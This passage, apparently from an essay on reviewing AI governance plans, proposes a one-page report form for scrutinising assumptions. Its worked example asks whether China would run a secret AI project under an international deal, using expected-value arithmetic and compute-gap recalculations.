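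A reviewer who is sure that China would cheat on Plan A could reason the same way, and treat a clean inspection as proof that China hid its cheating well. So reviewers should also say in advance what would make them withdraw an objection, and give each objection a probability so that others can later score it like any other forecast.

### A one-page report form

The reviewer can fill in one page for each assumption that the plan depends on. The example below concerns a secret Chinese project. According to a passage quoted by a commenter on the AI Futures Project's post, such a project has less than a 10 per cent chance of victory in the scenario and so would not be worth attempting. The commenter objects that China would gain anyway, because the deal slows America down. But China would get that benefit by signing, whether or not it cheated.

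A better objection is that people sometimes accept a small chance of winning a large prize. Suppose, using invented numbers, that victory is worth 100 to China, and that a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of achieving it and a 40 per cent chance of being discovered, which would mean a loss of 20. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 2, slightly more than honesty. Judging whether cheating is worthwhile therefore requires an estimate of the harm from discovery as well as the chance of victory.

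| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A secret project can't gain a decisive advantage within ten years of the deal |
| Kind of claim | Forecast |
| If it is false | The open projects must speed up or risk losing, so alignment researchers get less time |
| Authors' support | Hidden chips would give the project about 1/30 of the leading laboratories' compute before the deal; it has roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching top-expert level undetected by 2040 |
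| Best objection | Cheating could still be worth the gamble if discovery cost little |
| Number recalculated | A 30-fold gap lasts ten years only if algorithms become less than about 1.4 times as efficient each year; at 3 times a year, close to the current rate that Scher and colleagues give, it lasts about three years |
| Limits of the recalculation | It ignores Plan A's restrictions on algorithms, the chance of discovery, and the work still to do after catching up |
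| Signpost | For two years running, researchers match an older model with less than 70 per cent of the compute they needed the year before |
| Action to protect it | Regulators restrict research on more efficient algorithms from the first day of the deal |
| Hedge | Governments agree beforehand how much faster the open projects may go if the signpost appears |
| Verdict | Plausible if the restrictions work; unsupported if they don't |
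| What would change the verdict | Outsiders run the team's full model with efficiency doubling and tripling each year |
| Reviewer's access and interests | Public sources only; the reviewer adds who paid, who chose her and what she thought of the plan beforehand |
| Authors' answer, and change to the plan | Blank until the authors reply, with a date by which they have agreed to do so |
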